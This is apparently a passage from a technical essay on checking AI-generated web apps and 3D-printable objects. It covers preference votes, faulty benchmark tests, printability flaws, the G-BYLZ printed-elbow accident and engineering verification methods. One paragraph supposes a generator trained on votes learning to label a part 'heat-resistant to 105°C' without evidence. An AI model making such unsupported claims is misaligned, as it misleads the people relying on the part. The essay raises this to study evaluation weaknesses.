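| Has the appearance the user asked for | 9.7% |
| Maintainability | 9.6% |
| Visual quality | 9.0% |

Function had the highest weight and visual quality the lowest, but the gap is modest. With nine aspects, equal weights would be 11.1% each. The weights imply an average rank of about fourth for function and about sixth for visual quality.

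The survey drew 899 responses, and the researchers kept the 141 that took more than two minutes. These came from the company's developers, lawyers, operations staff and others, who may not resemble the users of a public voting site. Only two were designers, and that group gave visual quality the highest weight of any aspect.

People who say they prefer function may still not notice when a function is missing. The rater who chose the crashing game might have ranked function first in a survey and never discovered the crash. *WebCoderBench* has a similar weakness, because its AI judge checks for the requested functions by reading the code. *WebCraftBench* criticizes this approach for giving credit to features that users can't reach.

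### How far access helps

Even so, letting raters use the artifact probably removes much of the problem. Anyone who tries it can easily find a crash in the main part of a game or a button that does nothing. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated game in the style of Super Mario that appeared to have everything the user had asked for. An AI judge that inspected the game without playing it gave it 8 out of 10 for functionality. When an agent played it, the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap. A person playing the game would have noticed this within seconds, but raters who saw only a screenshot would have missed it, however many voted.

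The judge then lowered its score only to 7, which seems high for a game that stops at the first obstacle. Its scores for functionality matched human ratings in 53% of comparisons, and its overall rankings matched in 62%. These figures count ties as a separate outcome, so they aren't directly comparable with the 85.3% for *WebCraftBench*. Yang and colleagues also found that people could more easily say which of two applications was better than score each one for function or looks. That is one reason to keep using comparisons, provided raters have tried both applications.

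Access helps most with faults that appear in ordinary use. The agent in *WebCraftBench* typically ran about 94% of an application's functions, but it could take up to 100 steps and received suggestions based on the code it had not yet run. Most voters are unlikely to be as thorough. If a program fails on one input in 50, two randomly chosen tests have a 4% chance of revealing the fault, and 34 tests have a 50% chance. Careful testers can do much better by choosing awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number. The students in the programming study rarely did this, although they could have.

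Developers could therefore give raters suggestions along with access. A voting site might show which buttons nobody has pressed yet, or list the requested features and ask the rater to try each one before voting. It could also record whether the rater started the game, and discard the vote if they didn't. Faults that appear only under heavy use or attack would still need tests designed to find them.

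### Tests that reject correct work

Test results are sometimes wrong as well. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely cited coding benchmarks, tests whether AI models can fix reported problems in real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a solution counts only if it passes two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a successful fix. The other already passes and should keep passing, which shows that the fix hasn't broken something else.

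OpenAI created this version of the benchmark partly because some tests in the original were too specific or unrelated to the reported problem. For example, a user might ask for an error message when someone enters a negative length, but if the test accepts only a particular wording that isn't in the report, a programmer who writes an equally good message will fail.

The cleanup didn't remove all such tests. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, when the best model was failing 19% of it. Faulty tests may therefore have caused many of the remaining failures. The other problems probably have a lower share of bad tests, since models solved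 them more often.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. Scores on the benchmark's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tests matter more as models improve, because a growing share of the remaining failures are on problems whose tests reject correct solutions.

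Testing by AI agents adds another source of error. When an agent reports that a feature doesn't work, the feature may be broken or the agent may have failed to find it. The testing software can also fail. In *Cookie-Bench*, 856 simple web pages appeared not to install, but in every case the software had timed out. Among the more complex applications, only 21% of the failures came from errors in the generated code.

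The harm done by a test that is too strict depends on how a developer uses it. If the test is used to filter finished programs, it discards some good ones, which wastes computing time but doesn't harm the user. Using it in training can be worse, because the generator is penalized for correct work and rewarded for guessing details that were not in the request. Developers can find such tests as OpenAI did, by examining the cases that good models keep failing. Tests that are too lenient are harder to find this way, because the programs they wrongly accept are not recorded as failures.

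### Code that passes but that nobody wants to keep

The maintainers of a software project may also reject a change that passes every test if it duplicates existing code, modifies unrelated files or is too hard to follow. They have to read, correct and extend the project's code for years.

Users' votes are a poor substitute for a maintainer's judgment. In the *WebCoderBench* survey, maintainability had a weight of 11.2% among developers but 6.8% among legal staff, who presumably never edit the code. Someone who tries a web page for two minutes has no reason to open its code, and tangled code runs as well as tidy code when they vote.

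Tests can measure parts of maintainability, such as how much code is duplicated or how many branches a function has, but judging whether a change suits a particular project still largely depends on people who know the project. To select for maintainability, a developer could use tests to discard programs that don't work and then ask maintainers, instead of users, to choose between the rest.

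## Household objects regenerated for 3D printing

People can try a web page before judging it, but printing an object can take hours, so they often choose a 3D model by how it looks on the screen. To find out what goes wrong in such models, Faruqi and colleagues had TRELLIS, one of the generators on 3D Arena, copy objects that people already print. The 100 most popular designs on Thingiverse, a website for sharing 3D printing files, gave them 120 separate models, and TRELLIS rebuilt each one in 3D from a single picture.

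Two experts in 3D modeling then compared each copy with its original and described every error that would affect how the object worked. They grouped and regrouped these descriptions until no new kinds of error turned up, and ended with nine.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Models affected | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous artifacts | Unwanted bumps, extensions or loose pieces | 65.8% | Look |
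| Missing openings | No opening or space for liquid or air | 48.6% | Look, knowing what the object is for |
| Hollowing errors | Solid parts are hollow, or hollow parts solid | 36.9% | Cut the model open on screen |
| Fused or duplicated features | Details repeat, pile up or merge | 27.0% | Look |
| Wall thickness issues | Walls are too thin or uneven | 20.7% | Measure |
| Fused joints | Hinges and other moving parts can't move | 13.5% | Cut the model open, or print it and try |
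| Broken or missing bridges | Parts that should connect don't | 10.8% | Look |
| Topological errors | The mesh has gaps or tears | 9.9% | Run a program that counts edges |
| Truncated features | Parts end too soon | 9.9% | Look |

The last column is a rough judgment, not a result of the study. The copies averaged 2.4 flaws, and 94 of the 120 had more than one kind.

The percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of models out of 111, not 120 (for example, 54 models with missing openings). Faruqi and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the other nine models had no flaws, 45% of all 120 would have missing openings.

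These rates come from a hard test, because one picture can't show an object's back or inside and TRELLIS had to generate those parts without a reference. Several pictures would probably have prevented some of the flaws. The rates also apply only to copies of existing designs made with TRELLIS, which dates from 2024 and already has a successor. Someone who types a request for a new object has no original to compare the result with.

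Faruqi and colleagues didn't collect votes, so the study shows how often attractive-looking copies had flaws but not whether people would have preferred the flawed ones. A developer could find out by having TRELLIS make several copies of each object, asking raters to choose between them, and checking whether the winners had fewer flaws on the experts' lists.

### A closed mug that holds nothing

The dragon mug's sealed lid counts as a missing opening, though the mug can still pass the closed-surface check.

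A more elaborate geometric test may not help. Mathematicians classify closed surfaces by the number of holes through them. A mug has one, through the handle, because the space for the coffee is only a dent. A solid mug-shaped block with a handle also has one, so counting holes can't distinguish it from a working mug. A mug that is sealed but hollow has a mesh with two separate surfaces, the outside of the mug and the wall of the cavity. A program could easily detect the second surface, but rejecting every object that has one would also rule out fishing floats, which need a sealed cavity.

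A better test for a mug is whether liquid poured in from above stays there. A program could divide the space in and around the mug into small cubes, then mark every empty cube that water could reach from above but not drain out of. If the marked cubes add up to 300 milliliters, the mug is big enough. The sealed mug would score close to zero. This test is not hard to write, but somebody first has to decide whether the object should hold liquid, as a mug should and a colander should not.

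These requirements varied widely across the other objects that Faruqi and colleagues generated. A knee brace in the style of blue jeans had no openings for its straps. A pair of butterfly-shaped glasses had filled-in lenses, and its side pieces weren't attached to the frame. A whistle in the shape of a seashell had no air chambers. After the researchers added them, the printed whistle produced a clear tone. Blowing a whistle to test whether it sounds is much easier than calculating this from its mesh.

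### What novices can find

About two thirds of the recorded flaws should be visible from outside to a careful person who knows what the object is for, according to the last column of the table. The other third are harder to see. A handle that is hollow by mistake looks the same as a solid one, though it is lighter and usually weaker. A fused hinge may look on screen just like one that turns, because the gap between the moving parts is narrow. The division isn't strict, since anyone can see a large tear in a mesh, and the rim of an open mug shows how thick the wall is at the top.

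Faruqi and colleagues tested how well beginners find such flaws. They recruited 12 people from a university campus who had never used 3D modeling software or a 3D printer, and showed them five of the copies, each with one to four flaws. The participants described what they saw as they inspected each model, and found 90.4% of the flaws. Missing openings and extraneous artifacts were among the easiest to spot, while topological errors were the hardest.

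The participants did much better than the online crowd did on the brackets, but their task was different. They only had to recognize that something was wrong, not estimate how far a part would bend. They were also looking for flaws, whereas voters on 3D Arena received little guidance. Someone who would notice a sealed lid when asked to look for problems might still vote for the mug because they like its dragon.

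The five models also covered only some of the flaws. The statistical tests compare six of the nine types. Faruqi and colleagues name five of those six, and neither hollowing errors nor wall thickness is among them, so at least one of these two hidden flaws was missing from the test. Faruqi and colleagues describe their result as applying to visible flaws.

The study suggests an inexpensive change to how developers collect preference feedback. Before each vote, they could ask raters to name anything that would stop each object from working. This would direct raters' attention to the visible flaws, and developers could use measurements to find the hidden ones.

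### Repairs that only look finished

The participants then tried to repair the flaws with InstructMesh, a tool built by Faruqi and colleagues. TRELLIS works in two stages, first making a coarse model out of small cubes, then turning it into a detailed mesh. InstructMesh changes the cubes, which is easier than editing the mesh. To open the dragon mug, the user paints over the lid and types that the mug should be open. GPT-4, a language model, chooses one of six operations, in this case one that wears away material. The tool shows in red what it will remove, and once the user agrees, TRELLIS makes a new mesh from the altered cubes. The whole process, including the original generation, takes about 44 seconds of computing.

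An expert judged that the novices had repaired 140 of 156 flaws. In 11 of the 16 failures, the novice believed the repair had worked. Faruqi and colleagues emphasize how closely the novices agreed with the expert, since these 11 cases are only 7% of all the flaws. But if developers trained a model on the novices' verdicts, most of the failed repairs would count as successes.

Topological errors were the hardest to find but took a minute and a half to repair on average, half as long as truncated features took. A program that found these errors and left the repair to the user would therefore do the most difficult part of the work.

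InstructMesh can't repair very small flaws. Its grid is 64 cubes across, so for a mug 10 centimeters tall, each cube is about 1.6 millimeters wide. A wall that should be 2 millimeters thick is little more than one cube thick, and the tool can't thicken it by half a millimeter.

In a second study, 12 other novices saw each flawed model next to a corrected version and tried to reproduce the correction, so the study tested the controls rather than their ability to find flaws. Half preferred typing instructions and half preferred choosing an operation and adjusting it with sliders, but all 12 wanted both options. They rated the previews at nearly 7 out of 7 for showing what an edit would do.

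Neither study tested printed objects or compared InstructMesh with asking the generator to try again. The expert judged the repairs from the meshes. A mug that looks open on screen will probably hold coffee, but it is harder to tell by looking whether a thickened wall is strong enough.

### Restyling an object without weakening it

Changing the appearance of a working object can also weaken it. Several AI tools restyle existing 3D models from a text prompt, for example by giving a plain pen holder a brick texture. They change the shape of the surface as well as its color, which can make a thin part thinner or add weight where the object can't support it.

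In *Style2Fab*, Faruqi, Katary and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by restyling only the decorative parts. Their software divides a model into segments and compares each one with segments that people have labeled as functional or decorative. Each new segment gets the majority label of its five closest matches. A planter's flat base should then stay flat while its sides change. In tests on single-piece objects, the software recognized 88% of the functional segments, so the user would have to correct the labels of about one in eight to protect them all. It also labeled some decorative segments as functional, which only leaves them unstyled.

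Strength is harder to assess segment by segment, because decoration on one part can add weight that another part has to carry. In *MechStyle*, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated how restyling affected the whole object. They chose 30 popular Thingiverse models that were strong enough in their original form and restyled each in six ways, including "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". They then used finite-element analysis to simulate dropping each of the 180 results 1.5 meters onto a hard surface. A model failed if the stress anywhere in it exceeded 45.6 megapascals, the point at which PLA, a common printing plastic, begins to deform permanently.

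Only 46 of the 180 restyled models (about 26%) passed. The brick pen holder reached four times the permitted stress. The same pen holder passed in the style "green" because its color changed but its shape hardly did. A brick phone stand also passed because its walls were thicker than the pen holder's. Someone who liked the brick texture would have had no simple rule for predicting which of the two objects would break.

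MechStyle, the system that the researchers built to prevent such failures, runs the simulation during the restyling. The restyling takes 200 steps, each of which moves the points on the surface slightly in or out. After some of the steps, the software calculates the stress s at each point as a fraction of a limit. It then multiplies the point's later movements by a number that shrinks as the stress approaches that limit. In one version, the number is

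exp(−s/(1 − s)).

The stress limit is a fifth of the stress at which PLA deforms, which leaves a margin for error. A point on the surface at 20% of the limit can still move 78% as far as the prompt would otherwise move it. This falls to 37% at half the limit and 2% at 80% of the limit. Colors can change everywhere because they don't affect strength.

Running the simulation after every restyling step would be too slow. A step takes less than three seconds, but a simulation takes almost five minutes, so 200 of each would take more than 15 hours. In one of the faster versions, the software runs a new simulation only when some point has moved by more than 10% of the object's thickness there. Another version also lowers this threshold where the stress is already high, so smaller changes to weak places trigger a new simulation.

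The researchers tested 12 versions of the system on the same 180 combinations of model and style. In the worst version, 80% of the results passed the drop test, and in the best three, all of them did. The restyled objects seemed to match their prompts about as well as before, but the researchers measured this with software that compares pictures with text and didn't ask people which versions they preferred. A difference too small for the software to detect reliably might still matter to a buyer.

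MechStyle protects the strength a model already has. According to MIT News' *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use*, the system can't yet strengthen a weak model, so a user who uploads one gets an error message. This would be a serious restriction for objects made by a generator like TRELLIS, because they may be weak from the start.

Developers can also train the generator itself to make objects that are easier to print. Wu and Li (2025), in *From Prompts to Printable Models*, did this to reduce the need for supports, the temporary scaffolding that a printer builds under overhanging parts. They used offset DPO, a version of DPO that requires a wider gap between the preferred and rejected objects when the preferred one is much better. The trained generator's objects needed less support, and their shapes were of similar quality. A rater can't tell from a finished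 figurine how much support it needed. But using less support is desirable, not required, so developers can trade it against other qualities.

### Testing for the intended use

MechStyle uses the same simulated drop to guide the restyling and to test whether the result is strong enough. A pass rate of 100% therefore shows that the system is very good at avoiding failure in that simulation, but it is weaker evidence that the printed objects would survive a real drop. Faruqi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out the printing method and the slicer settings. Printed plastic is often weaker between its layers than along them, so the direction in which a handle is printed can determine whether it snaps.

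Falling is only one of the things that can happen to an object. The researchers chose a drop because it applies to almost anything and beginners may not know what loads an object has to carry. One example from MIT News is a cactus-shaped wall hook for coats and backpacks. A hook might survive a fall but bend under a heavy backpack, and plastic can sag slowly under a load it could easily carry for a minute.

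PhysiOpt, another system from MIT, simulates the intended use instead. According to MIT News' *Mixing generative AI with physics to create personal items*, the user specifies the force the object should withstand, its material and how it is supported. The software then adjusts the shape until it can carry the load. This is a better test for the hook, provided the user knows how much a full backpack weighs and anticipates that a child might hang from it. The developers hope that AI models will eventually suggest the loads.

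An object with the right shape can also fail because of its material. In *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning*, Du, Zheng and Zhang (2026) printed four test shapes for eight tasks, following the advice of several automatic systems, and wrote a pass-or-fail test for each task. For example, one part had to keep its shape in a hot parked car, so they heated it to 85°C for half an hour and checked whether it had bent permanently by more than 2% of its overhang.

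With advice from a system that relied mainly on the shape of the 3D model, 12 of 24 attempts produced a sound print, but four of those prints failed the test for their task. Another system combined the same shape analysis with a language model and a database of materials. Its advice led to 18 sound prints, of which 16 passed. These numbers are small, but they show that an object can print well and still be unsuitable for its task. A picture wouldn't have revealed the problem, since two parts can look identical even if only one of them softens in the heat.

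Preference feedback could reflect such failures if it came from people who had used the printed objects. Stevenson (2026), in *Could AI Generators Eventually Replace 3D Model Repositories?*, reports that Printables, a website similar to Thingiverse, lets users hide AI-generated models. Many makers object to these models, particularly those that nobody has successfully printed. A site like this could ask people to vote only after printing and using both objects. Their votes would then reflect a sealed lid or a leak even if nobody had listed the requirement it violated. But the votes would arrive slowly, and they would still miss later failures, such as a handle that snapped after a year.

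## A 3D-printed aircraft part and how engineers verify requirements

On 18 March 2025, a 3D-printed part softened beside the engine of a small aircraft that was coming in to land. The aircraft, G-BYLZ, was a Cozy Mk IV, a light plane that owners build from a kit. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) does not report that AI had any role in designing the part. The case is relevant to generated artifacts because the property that failed was hidden, and the owner who installed the part had relied on a seller's word for it.

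The pilot was approaching Gloucestershire Airport and planned to break off the landing and climb away. About 500 feet above the ground, he opened the throttle and found that the engine had lost all power. He cleared a road and a line of bushes but came down short of the runway and hit the antennas that guide aircraft toward it. He had minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed.

Investigators found that a plastic elbow, a bent pipe on the engine's air intake, had collapsed and cut off most of the airflow. The air filter, which had been clamped to the front of the elbow, was lying loose under the engine cover.

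### A higher number on paper

A plastic's glass transition temperature is the temperature at which it changes from hard to soft and flexible. The owner who installed the elbow had bought it at an airshow in the United States and understood from the vendor that it was ABS plastic reinforced with carbon fiber. The listed glass transition temperature for that material was 105°C. The aircraft's plans show a different elbow, made from four layers of glass-fiber cloth in an epoxy resin that softens at 84°C. Because the printed part's listed temperature was higher, the owner was satisfied that it was suitable.

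Tests on two samples after the accident gave softening temperatures of 52.8°C and 54.0°C, about 50 degrees below the vendor's figure and 30 degrees below the resin's. The AAIB did not identify the exact plastic, so the reason for the difference is unknown. An elbow that softened at 105°C could have looked the same as this one.

Even a correct figure of 105°C would not have shown that the two elbows were equivalent. The elbow in the plans includes a short aluminum tube at the end where the filter attaches, and the tube supports that end even when the resin is hot. The printed elbow had no tube. Anyone who compared the part with the plans could have seen this, but measuring the softening temperature required a laboratory instrument.

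The new fuel system had run for 37 hours before the accident, so ordinary use had not revealed the problem either. The AAIB suggests that the elbow may have failed on this approach because the pilot had extended an airbrake under the aircraft's belly, possibly drawing hot air from around the exhaust pipes down over the elbow.

### How the elbow escaped review

The owner had installed the elbow while replacing the aircraft's fuel injection system. In the UK, the Light Aircraft Association (LAA) reviews such modifications. Its engineers decided that the proposal was feasible and classed it as minor, then asked the owner for a full description, including a list of parts. The owner listed the components of the new fuel system but left out the elbow. The LAA approved the system in 2022, after flight tests, without knowing about the elbow.

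A complete list would have given the engineers a chance to question the part, though they might still have accepted the vendor's figure of 105°C, as the owner did. But *System Verification*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, requires tangible evidence, meaning facts that someone can demonstrate by inspection, measurement, testing or calculation. A simple heat test would probably have been enough. Du and colleagues heated their printed car part to 85°C for half an hour, about 30 degrees above the temperature at which the elbow's plastic softened.

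The AAIB reported that the Light Aircraft Association (LAA) planned to send all its inspectors an alert about 3D-printed parts. The LAA would also cite the alert in its data sheets for every engine type, so that inspectors would see it whenever an aircraft's permit came up for renewal. In July 2026 the LAA's *New Technical Leaflet* (2026) announced guidance for builders, who cannot assume a printed part's properties from the name of its material and must also consider the printing method, settings and orientation. The leaflet also reminds them to declare significant modifications that involve printed parts. The LAA's news list up to mid-November 2026 includes the leaflet but no alert on the subject, though the association may have sent one to inspectors without announcing it.

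US regulators have acted against printed parts that had not failed. AVweb's *FAA Flags 3D Printed Cockpit Accessories As Unapproved Parts* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration advised owners to look for certain printed cup holders, headset holders and similar accessories, and to set them aside until someone had determined whether they were eligible for installation. The seller had no approval for them. Under this rule, missing evidence is enough to keep a part out of an aircraft. In a preference vote, by contrast, a property that raters know nothing about doesn't count against either option.

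Suppose a model designs an elbow and, without evidence, labels it "heat-resistant to 105°C". Raters who can't measure the softening temperature might sensibly prefer that elbow to one with no stated limit. Training on their choices would then make such claims more common, whether or not they were true.

### Demands, wishes and incomplete lists

Engineers try to avoid gaps like these by writing down what a design must do before they judge it. *Engineering Design*, a standard textbook by Pahl, Beitz and colleagues, calls every item on the list a requirement and divides the items into compulsory demands and optional wishes (described in Becattini and Cascini, 2014, *General-Purpose Requirements Checklist for Improving the Completeness of a Design Specification*). Daalhuizen uses "requirement" only for the compulsory items.

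One demand for the elbow might be that the inlet shall stay open at the highest temperature under the engine cover, with the air filter clamped on. Low weight would be a wish. The owner compared the plastic with the resin in the plans, but the 84°C figure is a property of that resin and may be well above or below the temperature the elbow had to withstand. The AAIB does not give the temperature around the elbow, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

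Becattini and Cascini also cite criteria for a good requirements list from another textbook, by Roozenburg and Eekels. Among other things, the list should cover every relevant objective, and each requirement should be measurable and possible to check with the information available. For example, "heat-resistant" could be made measurable as "the inlet shall narrow by no more than 2 millimeters after an hour at 100°C," although someone would have to justify both numbers.

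Covering every objective is the hardest of these tests to meet. In *Identification and application of requirements and their impact on the design process* (Chakrabarti, Morgenstern and Knaab, 2004), four experienced mechanical designers thought aloud while they designed or redesigned a swiveling mount for an optical device. On average, only 30% of the requirements they identified came from the written assignment. Another 46% came up while they worked on their own proposals, often because a particular solution created a new problem. Together, the designers applied only 191 of the 231 requirements they identified, overlooking about one in six.

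Four designers are too few to give reliable rates, but the pattern matters for automatic checks on a generator. Developers who write all the checks before seeing any output will probably miss requirements that only particular designs reveal. For example, they might not think to require that a mug have an open top until a generator produces a sealed one.

Daalhuizen recommends going through a product's whole life, from manufacture and installation to maintenance and disposal, and asking what each stage requires. For the elbow, installation would have included clamping on the filter, which might have drawn attention to the aluminum tube. For a mug, maintenance includes washing it in a dishwasher, which may be hotter than the coffee.

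### Four ways to verify a requirement

Once engineers have listed the requirements, they decide how to check each one. *Product Verification*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, describes four methods.

*Inspection* means looking at the product, or at its drawings and records. NASA's example is a safety pin that must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". Raters also look at the product, but an inspector knows beforehand what has to be there. Someone inspecting G-BYLZ could have compared the engine with the parts list and found an unlisted elbow.

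*Analysis* means using a model to predict whether the design will meet the requirement. It is useful when no finished product exists, and it includes simulations such as the finite-element calculations for the restyled pen holders. It can also include verification by similarity, in which engineers rely on the record of an existing product. The owner reasoned this way, informally, about the elbow. Such reasoning is sound only if the two products share everything that matters, and these two differed in both the plastic and the tube.

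*Demonstration* means using the product to show that it does what the requirement calls for, without collecting detailed data. NASA suggests showing that a pilot can reach every control by having one go through the tasks of a flight in a cockpit mock-up. People who click through a generated web page before they vote do something similar, but nobody has given them a list of tasks.

*Test* means operating the product under controlled conditions and recording measurements. It gives the most detailed evidence but uses the most resources. *Prepare VVT Products*, a guide to planning verification, therefore recommends analysis where the other methods are impossible, too expensive or dangerous. But inaccurate inputs can make an analysis wrong. An engineer who calculated the elbow's stiffness at 80°C from the published properties of ABS would have mistakenly concluded that it was safe.

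NASA verifies a design once, no matter how many copies it plans to build, as long as the design doesn't change. Each copy then goes through a smaller set of acceptance checks for manufacturing faults. This saves money when many copies share a design, but a generator that makes a thousand different mugs has made a thousand designs, and each needs its own verification. Developers therefore need checks that software can run without supervision, like those they now use for generated CAD parts.

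Printing makes the acceptance checks more important too. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, a printed part's properties can depend on the process settings and the part's orientation during the build. Two people who print the same verified file may therefore get parts of different strength.

### A verification table for a mug

Engineers track all this in a table, usually called a verification matrix. NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* recommends giving each requirement a unique number and naming its source document. The table should include only mandatory requirements, which are written with "shall". *Prepare VVT Products* adds columns for the verification method, the project stage for the check, and the procedure. Engineers enter the results as they come in. The European space standards body, ECSS (2010), has a similar system, with a central control document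 and separate reports for tests, analyses, inspections and reviews of the design.

A short table for the dragon mug might look like this. The results are invented, and engineers wouldn't normally include the last column.

| No. | Requirement | Method | Result | Could raters fill in this row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The top shall be open | Inspection from above | Open: pass | Yes, if they see the top and answer yes or no for each mug |
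| M2 | No wall shall be thinner than 2 mm | Analysis of the mesh | 1.7 mm at the thinnest point: fail | No, the thickness is hidden |
| M3 | The mug shall stay upright, full or empty, on a 5° slope | Analysis of the tipping angle | Tips at 8° empty and nearly 30° full: pass | No, they can't see how the weight is distributed |
| M4 | An adult shall be able to lift the full mug by its handle without touching the wall | Demonstration by five adults | All five could: pass | Only if they lift a printed mug |
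| M5 | The mug shall hold 300 ml of water, poured in at 95°C, for an hour without leaking or losing its shape | Test of a printed mug | Not yet done | No, a picture shows neither leaks nor softening |

The figures in M3 are for the mug with a hollow base and a solid dragon. Filling this mug makes it steadier, because the water sits low and near the middle. An engineer who checked only the full mug would have missed how easily it tips when empty.

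This mug isn't ready to use, because it fails M2 and nobody knows whether it meets M5. When a result doesn't match a requirement, NASA tells engineers to stop and find out whether the product or the procedure is at fault. The software might have measured the wall across a decorative groove, for example. For M5, placing dry paper under the mug would be a better way to detect a leak than weighing the mug before and after the hour, because hot water evaporates and even a sound mug would get lighter.

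If the wall is too thin, the designer has to thicken it. That changes the mug's weight and perhaps the space inside the handle, so M3 and M4 need checking again. Preference training has no equivalent recheck. A vote for the old mug stays in the training data unchanged, and a reward model may apply it to the new one.

Raters could fill in M1, and M4 if they had the printed object. But each mug needs its own verdict in the table, and a choice between two mugs doesn't provide one. The "both are bad" option in *3DGen-Bench* comes closer, though it doesn't record which requirement each object failed. Ordinary preference votes are better suited to the wishes, such as a handsome dragon, once a mug has passed every row.

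A missing row is harder to notice than an unfinished one like M5. The LAA's engineers could question any part that the owner had listed, but the form gave them no sign that another part existed. One remedy is to build the list from the finished object as well as from the designer's description, by matching each part of the engine to an entry. For a generated CAD assembly, software could do the matching.

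### Safety margins

A safety margin is how much more a product can withstand than it needs to. Engineers include one because materials vary, calculations are approximate, and people use things in unexpected ways. NASA does part of its verification under the most extreme conditions a product is likely to meet, to confirm that the design still works "with the expected margins". MechStyle, the restyling system, left a large margin by limiting stress to a fifth of what the plastic could take.

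The mug passes M3 with only 3 degrees to spare. Its center of mass is 7 centimeters up and 3 centimeters toward the handle, on a base with a radius of 4 centimeters. If the printer put slightly more plastic into the dragon and moved the center of mass another 4 millimeters toward the handle, the mug would tip at arctan(0.6/7), or 4.9 degrees, and fail. The version with evenly distributed weight has its center of mass 5 centimeters up and 1 centimeter toward the handle, so it tips at arctan(3/5), about 31 degrees. The same shift would lower that angle only to arctan(2.6/5), about 27 degrees. Both versions pass, but only the second would still pass if the calculation were slightly off.

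A margin protects against ordinary errors in a figure, but it may not help when the figure is far off. Suppose the owner of G-BYLZ had required the elbow's plastic to soften at least 20 degrees above the resin in the plans, at 104°C or more. The vendor's stated 105°C would still have met the limit. A margin wide enough to cover a 50-degree error would have ruled out most common printing plastics, but measuring a sample would have revealed the error.

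Margins matter more when preference feedback guides a generator. If raters like slim mugs, and a gate rejects every wall under 2 millimeters, training will favor walls as close to 2 millimeters as possible. If the printer makes walls slightly too thin as often as slightly too thick, about half of the mugs designed at exactly 2 millimeters will be too thin once printed. The developer can prevent this by setting the gate higher, for example at 2.3 millimeters, so that the most popular designs still have room for error.

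### Validation

A mug can meet every requirement in its table and still be bad. The dragon's wing might press against the drinker's nose, or the handle might be too hot to hold when the coffee is ready to drink. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. NASA uses "verification" for the question "Was the end product realized right?" and "validation" for "Was the right end product realized?"

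In verification testing, engineers or technicians usually compare the product with its approved requirements in a controlled environment, so that they can find the cause of any failure. Validation testing checks whether typical users can do what they need to do with the product under realistic conditions. NASA compares the validation results with the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system. For the mug, this might be a few sentences about someone who fills it from a coffee machine, carries it to a desk and washes it each evening. A mug too tall to fit under the machine would fail validation even if no row mentioned its height.

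Validation requires human judgment, and preference feedback could supply some of it if the raters had used the printed mugs and were similar to the eventual users. Five adults, for example, may have no trouble with a handle that is too big for a child.

Realistic use can miss rare conditions, however, as the elbow's 37 hours in service showed. Engineers therefore deliberately test some hard cases, such as a long run on the ground on a hot day with little air flowing past the engine. They also revise the requirements after problems in service. The LAA's leaflet, for example, lists what builders should find out about a printed part before they fly with it. A developer who collects comments along with votes could revise a generator's requirements in the same way. If several people wrote that the dragon's wing got in the way, the developer could add a row to the table for the clearance above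 the rim, and software could check every later mug against it.

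## Objects that must stand up, trained on a physics simulator

A physics simulator can check whether an object stands by placing it on a virtual floor and applying gravity. Direct Simulation Optimization (DSO), a method from the University of Oxford, uses the results instead of the usual human judgments to label outputs as better or worse for preference training.

Like the dragon mug, any object on a level floor needs its center of mass above its support area to stand. This is the area inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around every point where the object touches the floor, so a chair's support area includes the space between its legs.

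Suppose two printed dragons have the same outer shape and lean forward over a base that extends 2 centimeters from its middle. One is solid, and its center of mass is 2.5 centimeters forward of the middle, so it falls. The other has a sealed void in its head and neck that takes up a fifth of the volume and is centered 6.5 centimeters forward. Its center of mass is at (2.5 − 0.2 × 6.5)/0.8 = 1.5 centimeters, so it stands. Raters could not tell the two apart from pictures. People judge stability fairly well by eye, but they presumably assume that an object has uniform density.

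*Make It Stand* (Prévost, Whiting and colleagues, 2013) presents a design tool that uses such voids. The user supplies a shape, the points it should stand on and the direction of gravity. The software then trades off removing material from the inside against deforming the outside, as the researchers explain in TCT Magazine's *making it stand with make it stand*. They also point out that imbalance gives a still figure a sense of movement, which is why many 3D models have poses that could never stand. If raters like that sense of movement, they could end up preferring figures that fall over.

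### 312,000 objects on a virtual floor

*DSO* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses TRELLIS, the generator that made the flawed copies of household objects. TRELLIS sometimes produces a 3D model that falls over, even when the picture shows the object standing up.

To collect training data, the researchers took about 13,000 objects from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D models, and rendered six pictures of each. TRELLIS made four models from every picture, or 312,000 in total. The researchers chose people, animals and everyday items because these include many two-legged and slender shapes, which are hard to balance. They left out objects whose original models couldn't stand.

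Each generated model started upright on flat ground in a simulator called MuJoCo and was left to come to rest. It counted as stable if its final tilt was less than 20 degrees. About 72,000 models, or 23%, were stable. On the pictures that Li and colleagues later used for testing, 85% of TRELLIS's models were stable. They don't explain the gap, though their choice of difficult shapes may account for some of it.

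Li and colleagues computed all the simulator's results before training. Scoring new objects during training, as a reward model does in RLHF, would have required converting each of the generator's outputs to a mesh and simulating it, which they considered too slow.

### Two ways to train on the verdicts

TRELLIS makes a shape by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train such a generator, developers add noise ε to an existing shape x and have the network predict what they added. Its error is

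E(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

where t is the noise level, x_t is the noisy shape and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Lowering the error on a shape generally makes the generator more likely to produce shapes like it.

For DPO, Li and colleagues paired a stable model x_w with an unstable model x_l made from the same picture. Let I(x) be the amount by which the error on x has fallen since DPO training began. DPO minimizes the average of

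−log σ(k · [I(x_w) − I(x_l)]),

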